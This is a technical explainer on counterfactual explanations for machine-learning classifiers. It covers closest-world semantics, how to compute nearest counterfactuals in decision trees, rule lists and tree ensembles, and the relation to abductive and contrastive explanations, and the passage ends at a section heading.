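# Counterfactual explanations generated from learned rules: what they can and cannot show

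## What counterfactual explanations and learned rules are

In machine learning, a counterfactual explanation states which changes to an input would alter a model's decision. For example, a bank might use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to approve or refuse loan applications. If the classifier refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, the bank could explain that it would have approved the loan had the applicant earned £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which brought the idea to automated decisions, uses these figures. Most methods construct a counterfactual example, an altered copy of the input that the model classifies differently, such as the same application with £45,000 in the income field. The explanation can imply more than this single example can establish, because an applicant who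 hears "£45,000" will assume that £50,000 would also be enough.

A learned rule is an if-then statement that a program has derived from data, for example "if income is above 40 and the applicant has missed no payments, approve". Each condition, such as "income above 40", is a literal. When such rules produce the decision, a program can compute counterfactuals from them by finding which literals' truth values would have to change. A large neural network has no such rules to read, so methods for these models search for an altered input that changes the decision, often by following gradients, the slopes of the model's output with respect to its inputs.

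Most other explanations answer the question "why?", while counterfactuals answer "why not?". Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a bank that refuses Alice. The bank refused her because she earns $20,000, and she would have been eligible with $35,000. The legal setting shaped the proposal by Sandra Wachter, a lawyer, and her colleagues, who wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without having to learn how the system works inside. On their account, a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on outside facts, whereas the older literature on explanation tried to convey the system's internal logic. This distinction is less clear for counterfactuals computed from rules, because the rules are, or at least appear to be, the internal logic.

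### Closest possible worlds

The sentence about the £45,000 is what philosophers call a counterfactual conditional, which has the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". On the strict analysis, it is true only if C holds in every relevant possible world in which A holds. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the problem with this analysis. "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race" can be true even though I would have lost as an athlete with a broken leg. The strict analysis doesn't allow this, because it requires me to win in every relevant world where I am an athlete, including those where my leg is broken. Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) therefore considered only the closest worlds in which A holds, meaning those most like the actual one. In the closest worlds where I am an athlete, my leg is not broken. Philosophers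 have since developed more refined strict analyses, but machine learning researchers adopted the closest-world reading.

The closest-world account leaves open what to say when several worlds tie for closest, and how to weigh similarity in one respect against similarity in another. Lewis proposed an answer to the second question, but Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* disputes it with counterexamples.

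Wachter and colleagues came to the idea of closest worlds through the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows p only if, were p false, the person would not believe it. The 2017 paper adapts this to "if q were false, S would not believe p", so that q explains the belief, and then replaces the belief with a model's score. The formula does not require q to be a good reason. In one of their examples, a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn, and the counterfactual is true of the believer whether or not star signs have anything to do with honesty. A counterfactual explanation is likewise a claim about the model, and it can be accurate even if the model has learned nonsense.

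*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) makes the translation exact. It treats inputs as worlds, with the input being explained as the actual world, and measures the distance between two inputs by the number of features (the separate items of information in an input) on which they differ. In one example, a classifier takes three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if the first two are both present, or if the third is. An input with only the first feature gets a 0. Adding either the second or the third feature changes the output to 1, while removing the first does not. The full closest-world explanation is therefore "if the second or the third feature had been present", and a method that returns one counterfactual example gives only half of it. With a numerical feature such as income, the full list of closest counterfactuals may be infinite. Counting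 changed features also makes an income of £45,000 as close as one of £4 million, so most methods measure distance differently.

### What a good counterfactual has to satisfy

Researchers usually want counterfactual explanations to have five properties. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) illustrates why with Alice, a mortgage applicant. If earning $10,000 more would be enough to get her the mortgage, telling her to earn $50,000 more is poor advice. So is telling her to change everything at once or to become ten years younger.

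- Validity: the model must give the altered input the desired decision. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) measures it as the proportion of people for whom the generated counterfactual succeeds.
- Closeness, or proximity: the altered input should lie near the original. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, a benchmark of counterfactual methods, combine ordinary geometric distance for numerical features with a count of mismatches for categories.
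- Few changes, or sparsity: the measure is the number of altered features, or their share of the total.
- Plausibility: the altered input should resemble real data. Furman and colleagues fit a statistical model to the data and compute how likely the altered input is under it. *NICE* (2021) treats plausibility as something that nobody can measure directly, so such a figure is a stand-in.
- Actionability: the person must be able to make the change. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) rules out changes to fixed features and lets age only increase, while *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024) counts the suggested changes that fall on a list of features the user has specified.

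A counterfactual can depend on how closeness is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law-school grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance produced a counterfactual with an absurd grade-point average of 8.4. It weighted a one-point change in grade-point average the same as a one-point change in exam score, although exam scores vary far more. When the researchers scaled each difference by the feature's spread, the same network and student gave a counterfactual with a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

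The properties also conflict. According to *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes an R package, a counterfactual with few changes tends to be close to the original input, but a close one tends to keep the old prediction and so fail on validity. Furman and colleagues compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found none that was best overall. Some of the methods that stayed nearest to the original input produced counterfactuals where real data are scarce. Part of the conflict is logical. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an answer while also building it only from values that the input lacks and guaranteeing a changed decision whatever the other features are. For example, if a model approves applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions, an applicant who meets neither can gain approval by meeting the first, but only if the second stays unmet.

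Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds no clear guidelines for choosing among the measures beyond a check of validity. Of the five measures, only validity involves the model's decision, and it checks only the output. The others concern the data, the person, or the size of the change. None of the five assesses faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches how the model reached its output.

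### What learned rules look like

A decision tree is a branching series of questions about an input. Each path from the first question to an endpoint, or leaf, is a rule, such as "if income is above 40 and debt is at most 10, approve". *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that every input ends in exactly one leaf, so exactly one rule applies to it.

In a rule list the order does the work. The program goes down the list and stops at the first rule whose conditions the input meets; that is the applied rule. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) prints one that an algorithm learned from census data to predict high or low income, which in plain words runs:

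1. Capital gains of 5,119 or more: high.
2. Otherwise, if single: low.
3. Otherwise, if privately employed with a bachelor's degree: high.
4. Otherwise, if holding a master's or doctorate: high.
5. Otherwise, if capital losses fall between 1,882 and 1,978: high.
6. Otherwise: low.

A single person with a doctorate and no capital gains meets the conditions of lines 2 and 4, and line 2 determines the prediction. Had the same person been married, the program would have gone on to line 4 and predicted a high income. This counterfactual comes straight from the rules and is valid and sparse, but it is hardly useful as advice. The last line is a default with no conditions, which applies to people who match none of the lines above. The leaves of a tree cannot overlap as lines 2 and 4 do, and *Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* (2024) credits this overlap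 for the ability of lists to express more than trees of comparable size. Lists and trees are still closely related. Any tree can be turned into a list, and *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) describes a list as a one-sided tree.

The rules in a rule set are unordered. Each rule assigns its class independently, so two rules may apply to the same input and assign different classes. The model then needs another procedure, such as a vote, to choose one.

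Fuzzy rules replace sharp cut-offs with truth degrees, which are numbers between 0 and 1. In the rule "if income is high and debt is low, approve", an applicant's income might count as high to degree 0.8 and their debt as low to degree 0.6. One convention gives the whole "and" the smaller value, 0.6, while another multiplies the two to get 0.48. If the class with the highest-scoring rule is chosen, a counterfactual can change the decision by weakening one condition until a rule for another class scores higher, without making any condition completely false.

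### Where the rule sits

Whatever its form, a rule can stand in three different relations to the model whose decision it explains.

Sometimes the rules are the whole model. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) reproduces a list by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. The list has three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, plus a default, and it is claimed to perform as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. A person can apply it by hand, and because the list is the model, any counterfactual that follows from the list also follows from the model. Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, also belong here because every condition in them is explicit and a program can reason over them all. This includes random forests, a type of ensemble that Verma and colleagues class as opaque, although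 no one could take in hundreds of trees at a glance.

In other systems, a neural network supplies the terms used in the rule. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, had a rule that an organism that is gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and round is probably *Neisseria*. Wachter and colleagues observe that early systems like this left the hard questions to people, who had already judged the stain and the shape. If a network instead makes those judgements from a microscope image, "gram-negative" and "round" become concepts, which are human-named properties that the model predicts before it predicts the class. The network that predicts them is a concept encoder. The program still executes the rule, so "had the organism not been round" concerns a real step in the computation, but the reason the network classified the organism as round remains hidden. In some designs, such as the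 Deep Concept Reasoner, a network also generates a separate rule for each input.

Finally, the rules may come from a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a black box's outputs, often only near one input. Wachter and colleagues warn that such an approximation can be accurate at the given input and "arbitrarily bad" for others, which matters because a counterfactual is a claim about another input. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore hold that regions extracted from a local surrogate come with no guarantee about the classifier itself. Close agreement in outputs also doesn't show that the surrogate has found the right conditions. Stefanowski cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which rule-based explainers failed to recover all the features in the true rule conditions as the number of features grew.

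Anyone who can run the black box can catch an invalid counterfactual from a surrogate by giving the black box the altered input and discarding the counterfactual if the decision stays the same. The same check works for a counterfactual from any source, including a gradient search that uses no rules. This leaves open whether having the rule makes the counterfactual more faithful to the model or only easier to find.

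## Finding the nearest counterfactual in a decision tree, rule list or tree ensemble

A decision tree divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each leaf, and every input in a region gets the same decision. A program that has the tree can therefore find the nearest counterfactual exactly. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) describes the method. The program lists the leaves with the wanted class, finds the point in each leaf's region that is nearest to the original input, and keeps the nearest of these points. Every input with the wanted class lies in one of the listed regions, so no counterfactual can be nearer.

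### A single tree

Suppose a bank uses the following tree, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

1. Income at most 40: reject.
2. Otherwise, debt at most 15: approve.
3. Otherwise, income at most 70: reject.
4. Otherwise: approve.

At the first question, the tree rejects an applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 20. Two leaves approve applicants. One requires an income above 40 and a debt of at most 15, so its nearest point is an income just over 40 with a debt of 15. The other requires an income above 70 and a debt above 15. The applicant's debt already meets that leaf's debt condition, so its nearest point is an income just over 70 with the same debt.

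Comparing these two options requires a common scale for income and debt. If income is measured in units of 10 and debt in units of 5, the first option's distance is about 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and the second's is about 3.2. The first is therefore nearer, but the second changes fewer features because it alters only income. The tree provides no basis for preferring either option. If debt were measured in units of 1, the first option's distance would be about 5.2 and the second would be nearer.

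Finding the nearest point within a leaf is easy when each question concerns a single feature, because the leaf's region is then a box with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. If the total distance is a sum of separate distances for each feature, the program can handle the features one at a time. It leaves a value alone if it is within the limits and otherwise moves it to the nearer limit. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada express this as taking the median of the current value, the lower limit and the upper limit. In the first approving leaf, the applicant's income moves to 40, the median of 38, 40 and infinity.

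An income of exactly 40 still leads to rejection, and there is no smallest income above 40, so "just over" has to mean some chosen margin. A larger margin gives the applicant some safety, and the program can provide one by shrinking each region before it searches.

Within each leaf of a tree of this kind, minimizing the sum of the changes gives the same counterfactual as minimizing the sum of their squares. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also state that this holds for the tree as a whole, but the best leaf can depend on which sum is minimized. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 32.5, the changes add up to 4.5 for the first option and 4 for the second, so the second is nearer. Their squares add up to 13.25 and 16, which makes the first nearer.

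In an oblique tree, a test can combine several features, such as "is income minus twice the debt at least 10?" An applicant could pass this test by earning more, owing less, or both, so the program can no longer treat the features separately. The regions still have flat sides, however, so standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point in each one. The method is linear programming if distance is the sum of the changes, and quadratic programming if it is the sum of their squares. On six datasets, the average search took at most 0.81 seconds for oblique trees and 0.14 seconds for ordinary ones.

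When the aim is to change as few features as possible, the input's path through the tree also narrows the search. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, observe that if changing one feature alters the decision, that feature must be tested on the path. The loan applicant's path tests only income, so a counterfactual with one change has to change income. If one change is not enough, the program follows the new path produced by each single change and considers the features tested there. With an income of 41, for example, the applicant reaches the question about debt. For a tree that is 10 questions deep and has 1,000 yes-or-no features, this leaves at most 100 pairs of changes to try, instead of about half a million.

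### Rule lists and rule sets

The loan tree is also a rule list, since at least one answer to each question ends the process. Each of its lines has a single condition. Lists often combine several conditions in a line, as in this one, which makes exactly the same decisions:

1. Income above 40 and debt at most 15: approve.
2. Otherwise, income at most 70: reject.
3. Otherwise: approve.

The last line approves the applicant only if both earlier lines fail. The second fails only if income is above 70. The first fails if income is at most 40, which is now impossible, or if debt is above 15, which is already true. The answer is again an income just over 70.

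Longer rule lists are harder to search. An input reaches the target rule only if every earlier rule fails, and a rule fails when any one of its conditions does, so the program has to choose a condition to break in each earlier rule. Ten earlier rules with three conditions each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, although many are impossible because the changes contradict each other or the target rule.

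*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) shows that this difference between trees and lists is fundamental. It considers versions of the problem of finding a set of features whose change would alter the decision. For decision trees, all of them can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For rule lists and rule sets, they are intractable. An earlier paper, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), found a similar divide between multilayer neural networks and a class of decision diagrams that includes trees. For the networks, finding the fewest features to change is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

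A list that is easy for a person to read can therefore be hard for a program to search. These results concern the worst case, though, and *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* warns against drawing immediate practical conclusions from them. A program can still try every combination in a list of six short lines.

In an unordered rule set, meeting the conditions of an approving rule may not be enough. Suppose one rule approves anyone with an income above 70, another rejects anyone with a debt above 25, and the default is to reject. Our applicant, with a debt of 20, can gain approval by earning just over 70. Someone with a debt of 30 would meet both rules at that income, and the decision would depend on how the model settles ties. The program therefore has to check the vote as well as the approving rule. If the default is the desired class, the simplest way to reach it is to make every rule fail.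 The number of ways to do this multiplies with each rule, as it does for the last line of a rule list.

### Why many trees are harder than one

In a tree ensemble, the trees vote, so a counterfactual has to change the result of the vote. Suppose three small trees replace the loan tree, and the majority decides. Tree A approves if income is above 40, tree B if debt is at most 15, and tree C if income is above 70. This forest makes the same decisions as the original tree, because the only ways to get a majority are to have an income above 70, which satisfies A and C, or an income above 40 and a debt of at most 15, which satisfies A and B.

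All three trees reject the applicant. Suppose a program tries the approving leaf of one tree at a time. Satisfying A alone or B alone wins only one vote. Satisfying C also satisfies A, which wins two votes, so the program would return an income just over 70, at a distance of 3.2. It would miss the option at a distance of 1.2, because that one requires changing A and B together.

An exact search has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. The leaves in each combination overlap in a single region, unless they contradict each other, as "above 70" in C and "at most 40" in A do. The loan forest has eight combinations, of which six are possible. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has 32¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 151 digits. Most are empty, but Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) counted the nonempty regions in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision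 forests* and found more than a million with only a handful of ordinary trees. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every forest.

### Exact search with a solver

In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) write the search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) instead of listing the regions. A MILP minimises a cost under linear constraints, with some unknowns restricted to whole numbers. In their method, OCEAN, the unknowns are the altered input's feature values and its path through every tree. General-purpose MILP solvers can discard large groups of possibilities at once and prove that no better answer remains.

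Some of the constraints make the input follow exactly one path in each tree. A yes-or-no variable for each level of each tree determines whether the input goes left or right there, so 100 trees of depth 5 need 500 variables. Earlier formulations used a variable for every leaf and every possible feature level, which made them much slower.

Further constraints settle the vote. Let *y* be 1 for a leaf that the altered input reaches and 0 for any other leaf. The score of class *c* is then

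$$z_c = \sum_{t}\sum_{v} w_t \, p_{tvc} \, y_{tv}$$

where *w* is the weight of tree *t* and *p* is the support that its leaf *v* gives to class *c*. The wanted class must have the highest score. In hard voting, each tree gives its whole vote to one class, while in soft voting it can split its support, for example 0.7 to approve and 0.3 to reject.

A single input must also be able to follow all the paths. For each feature, the program sorts all the thresholds in the forest and requires any input that exceeds one threshold to exceed all the lower ones. In the loan forest, this rules out an income that is above 70 in tree C but not above 40 in tree A.

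Users can add constraints for actionability, such as requiring one change to accompany another. They can also penalize raising a feature more than lowering it.

Parmentier and Vidal tested the method on eight datasets, using forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5 and 20 inputs from each dataset. Each counterfactual took 0.5 to 3 seconds on average. They compared the method with Feature Tweaking, a heuristic that tries alternative paths in one tree at a time. Feature Tweaking found no valid counterfactuals on two of the datasets. On the other six, the total distance of its counterfactuals was 1.4 to 31.7 times the minimum. An applicant who relied on the heuristic could therefore be told to make a far larger change than necessary.

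### Adding a plausibility constraint

The nearest counterfactual is often an unusual input. A forest's decisions can be almost arbitrary where training data was sparse, and the nearest region with the wanted class may be one of these sparse regions. Parmentier and Vidal exclude unusual inputs with an isolation forest, a set of randomly built trees that detects outliers. These trees tend to separate an unusual input from the rest of the data after only a few questions, so its paths are short. They build the isolation forest from training examples of the wanted class and require the counterfactual's average path to exceed a minimum length, set so that 10% of the training data would count as outliers. Since an isolation forest also consists of trees, the MILP can handle it with the same kinds of constraints.

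Without the constraint, none of the 20 counterfactuals for a credit-card dataset passed the test, and on four other datasets between 25% and 40% did. Adding the constraint necessarily made every counterfactual pass, and it roughly doubled the computing time. The average distance to the counterfactual on the credit-card data rose from 0.03 to 0.56. Parmentier and Vidal argue that this is not a trade-off, because a nearby counterfactual is of no use to a person if it is misleading. However, the isolation forest, like other measures, is only a proxy for plausibility.

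### Which solver is fastest

The forests in those tests were shallow. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada object that random forests normally use fully grown trees, which had average depths of around 30 in several of their datasets. They ran OCEAN on such forests for eight datasets with a limit of 500 seconds, and it finished in time with both of their distance measures on only two of the datasets.

Their alternative searches only the regions that contain at least one real data point. There are at most as many of these regions as data points, and the search took 1.3 seconds or less even with 1,000 trees. It always returns a valid counterfactual, and probably a more realistic one, but not the nearest. The nearest counterfactual was about half as far away on a breast-cancer dataset, and about a tenth as far on a spam dataset under the one measure that OCEAN completed.

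Khouna, Emine and colleagues compared four ways to compute the exact nearest counterfactual on ten datasets in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (May 2026). They used random forests with hard and soft voting, and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors. The standard ensemble had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5. They ran 250 searches for each dataset and configuration, with a limit of 900 seconds per search. All four methods solve the same problem, so once they finish, they find the same minimum distance and differ only in speed.

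| Approach | How it states the problem | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint programming | Chooses an interval for each numerical feature, with logical constraints linking the intervals to leaves | Soft-voting forests and XGBoost |
| MILP (OCEAN) | Uses linear constraints on paths, votes and thresholds | Some soft-voting cases, especially when only solving time counts |
| MaxSAT | Uses true-or-false statements, some compulsory and others carrying a penalty if false | Hard-voting forests |
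| SAT (MACE) | Solves a series of yes-or-no problems to close in on the nearest counterfactual | One of 3,380 comparisons |

The pattern follows from how each approach represents the vote. Hard voting counts the trees' votes, which true-or-false statements can express compactly. Soft voting adds up decimal scores, which takes a much larger set of statements in MaxSAT. Constraint programming also benefits from replacing exact feature values with intervals. The loan forest treats incomes of 45 and 60 the same, so the program needs only three income intervals: up to 40, from 40 to 70, and above 70.

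On soft-voting forests, the median time for constraint programming ranged from 1.4 seconds on a dataset of student results to 11.6 seconds on a spam dataset, while MILP took 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. Adding an isolation-forest constraint raised these ranges to 9.3 to 43.4 seconds for constraint programming and 25.8 to 132.5 seconds for MILP, and constraint programming remained faster on all ten datasets. Much of its lead came from faster setup, since the two methods had very similar solving times without the constraint. Both can return the best counterfactual found so far, with a limit on how much better the optimum could be.

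Khouna and colleagues designed the constraint-programming method themselves, although one of them, Thibaut Vidal, also co-created OCEAN. They tested ensembles of up to 500 trees, with a maximum depth of 8, so their results don't resolve the objection about fully grown forests.

Plausibility figures can depend heavily on the set-up. Without the constraint, the share of OCEAN's counterfactuals that counted as plausible rose from 0% in 2021 to 70% in the newer study for the credit-card data, but fell from 100% to 50% for the spam data. The newer study refined the path-length measure, trained different forests, and dropped the earlier restrictions on age and sex.

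When many people need explanations from the same model, a program can do most of the work in advance. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) convert the forest once into an equivalent set of boxes, much as the three voting trees above reduce to the single loan tree. They then index the boxes by class and position so the program can skip groups that are too far away. For forests of 100 trees of depth 5, each search took between a few milliseconds and a fraction of a second after this preparation. The number of boxes can grow exponentially as the trees get deeper, so this approach works best for small or shallow forests.

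### What "optimal" means

A counterfactual is optimal if no other counterfactual for the same model and constraints requires a smaller change, according to the chosen measure of change. Both of the loan applicant's options are therefore optimal, one by weighted distance and the other by the number of changes.

Parmentier and Vidal argue that optimal counterfactuals should gradually become a requirement for trustworthy systems, partly because their mathematical definition fully specifies them, whatever algorithm finds them. The definition does fix the minimum cost, but more than one counterfactual can have that cost. If the loan applicant owed 30 instead of 20, both options would have a cost of 3.2, and the program could return either. Khouna and colleagues acknowledge such ties in their work on counterfactual maps and accept any of the tied answers as optimal.

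A solver's numerical settings also affect the counterfactuals it finds. It may require the target class to score higher than the others by a small margin, and it works to a limited precision. For the 2026 comparison, Khouna and colleagues reduced OCEAN's margin from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ and tightened its tolerances so that its counterfactuals would agree more closely with the actual forest's predictions.

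The user's constraints can completely change which counterfactual is nearest. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada give the example of a 25-year-old man whom an oblique tree predicts to earn less than $50,000 a year. With no constraints, the nearest counterfactual changed his race, moved his native country from the United States to Peru, and gave him a capital loss of $1. When the researchers fixed his race, sex and native country, it gave him a vocational degree and a spouse in the armed forces, and cut his working week from 40 hours to 39. When they also fixed his education, marital status and family relationship, it gave him a federal job in the armed forces, a capital gain of $1 and a capital loss of $3. Each counterfactual was optimal under its constraints.

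## Why the rule that applied is not yet a counterfactual explanation

The loan tree rejects the applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 20 under its first rule, "income at most 40: reject". Raising the applicant's income above 40 would stop this rule from applying, but it would not guarantee approval, because other rules can also lead to rejection. With an income of 45 and the same debt, for example, the applicant would be rejected under another rule, which covers people with a debt above 15 and an income of at most 70.

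In a tree, every input that meets all the conditions of the applied rule gets the same decision. A counterfactual therefore has to break at least one of those conditions, but breaking one may not be enough. In a rule list, a counterfactual may not have to break any of them, because an earlier line can apply instead. Both happen in the census list from the first section, whose second line predicts a low income for anyone single. Take a single person with no degree and no capital gains or losses. If this person married, the second line would no longer apply, but the default line would, and it also predicts a low income. If the person stayed single but had capital gains of 5,119, the first line would apply and predict a high income.

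A program that turns a rule into a counterfactual must therefore also examine the rest of the model. Researchers who derive explanations by logical proof have defined what the program should look for.

### Why this decision, and why not another

Suppose a model κ assigns class *c* to an input *v*. An abductive explanation is a set of features *X* whose values in *v* guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are:

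$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

A contrastive explanation is a set of features *Y* that can change the decision while all the others keep their values:

$$\exists x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

In both cases, removing any one feature from the set must make the statement false. The set need not be the smallest possible, since a set of three features can meet this condition even if a different set of two would also make the statement true.

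Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the definitions with the three-feature classifier from the first section, which outputs 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both present, or if *x*₃ is. The loan tree has the same form, approving people whose income is above 40 and whose debt is at most 15, or whose income is above 70. The input (1,0,0), which gets class 0, corresponds to the applicant who is still rejected after the raise to 45. The only difference is that *x*₃ implies *x*₁ in the loan tree, because any income above 70 is also above 40, while the classifier's three features vary independently.

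To guarantee class 0, an abductive explanation must block both routes to class 1. Only fixing *x*₃ at 0 blocks the route through *x*₃. Fixing *x*₁ or *x*₂ at 0 would block the other route, but *x*₁ is 1 here, so *x*₂ must be fixed. The only abductive explanation is therefore {2,3}. Changing *x*₂ or *x*₃ alone brings class 1, while changing *x*₁ alone does not, so the contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}. Any larger set that works contains one of these and so includes an unnecessary feature.

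The two lists determine each other. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Each contrastive explanation is likewise a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones. In the example, {2,3} is the only minimal set that hits both {2} and {3}, while {2} and {3} are the two minimal sets that hit {2,3}. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this duality from older results about contradictory sets of logical formulas.

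Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that fixing a set of features guarantees the decision exactly when the set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. The decision is guaranteed exactly when no change to the remaining features can alter it, which means that no contrastive explanation lies entirely among those features.

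A decision can have far more abductive explanations than contrastive ones. If it has ten contrastive explanations, each a pair of features and no two with a feature in common, then each abductive explanation takes one feature from every pair, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that, for trees whose features are all yes-or-no, a program can compute every contrastive explanation in polynomial time, which is not true of the abductive ones. For each leaf with a different class, the program records the features on which the input conflicts with the leaf's path, and then it discards any set that contains another. A decision therefore never has more contrastive explanations than the tree has leaves. For rule lists, where such searches are intractable in the worst case, *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) uses the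 same definitions and duality but finds the explanations with a logic solver.

In the loan tree, the original applicant conflicts with one approving leaf on both income and debt, and with the other on income alone. The only contrastive explanation is therefore {income}. This leaves out the option of earning just over 40 and reducing the debt to 15, which was nearer by weighted distance. A contrastive explanation does not reflect how large a change has to be.

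This kind of explanation also leaves out the new values. The explanation {income} is correct for this applicant because some income would bring approval, but 45 would not. Amgoud and Cooper object that when a feature has several possible values, such an explanation guarantees that some change exists but doesn't identify it, which makes the explanation "of no use to a human user".

### Adding the new values and what has to stay fixed

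Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva supply the missing values with what they call a conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It has three parts: the features to change, an altered input called the witness that provides their new values, and a support, which is a set of features that have to keep their original values. If *C* is the set of changed features, *y* the witness and *S* the support, the explanation guarantees that

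$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in C} (x_i = y_i) \wedge \bigwedge_{j \in S} (x_j = v_j)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) \neq c$$

All the other features are free to take any value.

The input (1,0,0) has two such explanations. One is to change *x*₂ to 1 and keep *x*₁ at 1, whatever *x*₃ is. The other is to change *x*₃ to 1, whatever *x*₁ and *x*₂ are, so its support is empty. In the loan tree, the applicant with an income of 45 can gain approval by reducing the debt to 15 while keeping the same income, or by earning more than 70 with any debt.

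The support can contain features that the other explanations omit. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some abductive explanation of a decision exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. For (1,0,0), *x*₁ belongs to neither kind, yet changing *x*₂ has the desired effect only while *x*₁ stays at 1. An applicant who cut their working hours to sort out their debts, and whose income then fell to 39, would still be refused. Someone who saw only the abductive and contrastive explanations could reasonably conclude that *x*₁ was irrelevant.

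The algorithm that finds these explanations goes through the features twice and uses a solver for a yes-or-no check at each step. It starts with any input of a different class and initially allows every feature to change.

1. For each feature in turn, the program asks whether the class can still differ from the original if this feature goes back to its original value, along with all those it has already restored. If so, it restores the feature and takes the solver's example as the new witness. The features that it could not restore are the ones to change.
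2. The program now fixes every feature at its value in the witness. For each feature outside the set to change, it asks whether the witness's class is guaranteed even if this feature varies. If so, it frees the feature. Those that it could not free form the support.

If the program takes the features of (1,0,0) in numerical order, it can restore *x*₁ and then *x*₂, because (1,0,1) has both at their original values and has class 1. It cannot restore *x*₃, since that would bring back the original input. In the second pass it frees both *x*₁ and *x*₂, because any input with *x*₃ at 1 has class 1. If it had tried to restore *x*₃ before *x*₂, it would have reached the other explanation, with (1,1,0) as the witness. It could not then have freed *x*₁, because (0,1,0) has class 0. Both explanations are correct, and the order of the features determines which one a person receives.

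The second pass can skip the changed features because the guarantee always depends on them. If the new class held whatever value one of them took, the first pass would already have restored that feature's original value. The number of questions therefore grows only in proportion to the number of features, although a single question about a large model can be hard to answer.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using XGBoost ensembles with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3 or 4. It finished every time, taking 2.1 seconds on average (median 0.5). A contrastive explanation alone took 0.8 seconds on average and an abductive one 1.5 seconds, so the combined explanation takes about as long as computing one of each. The researchers also tried to list all the closest worlds for each prediction, which the full philosophical reading of a counterfactual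 requires. Of these attempts, 428 exceeded the five-minute limit. Among those that finished, the median number of closest worlds was 19, but one prediction had 17,697.

On average, the explanations changed about 2 features and held about 8 fixed. A counterfactual example shows only the changes, so it leaves out about four times as much as it shows. Even so, 58% of the features were free to vary, and only 0.2% of the explanations covered nothing beyond the witness itself. The 58% is slightly inflated because it includes features that were free only because the model never used them. In promoters, a dataset of DNA sequences, the ensemble used just one of the 58 features. Among the features that the models did use, 49% were free.

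The guarantees were weaker for small neural networks trained on the same data. The explanations again changed about 2 features, but the support grew to about 21, and 22% of the explanations covered only the witness. In about a third of cases, the solver's witness lay almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, where nearly any other change could undo the new decision. When the researchers replaced each witness with one that changed the same features but lay further from the boundary, the share of explanations that covered only the witness fell to 12%.

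The guarantee lets the free features vary but holds the changed features and the support at exact values, which limits it for numerical features. If the witness has an income of 71, the explanation alone does not guarantee approval at an income of 80, even though the loan tree would approve both. For abductive explanations in single trees, Izza and colleagues relax a similar restriction by using the ranges on the tree's path. In their example of a tree trained on reoffending data, the exact explanation "two earlier offences and an age of 25" becomes "two or three earlier offences and an age of 25 or less", which covers many more people and is just as certain.

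### Conditions that the decision did not need

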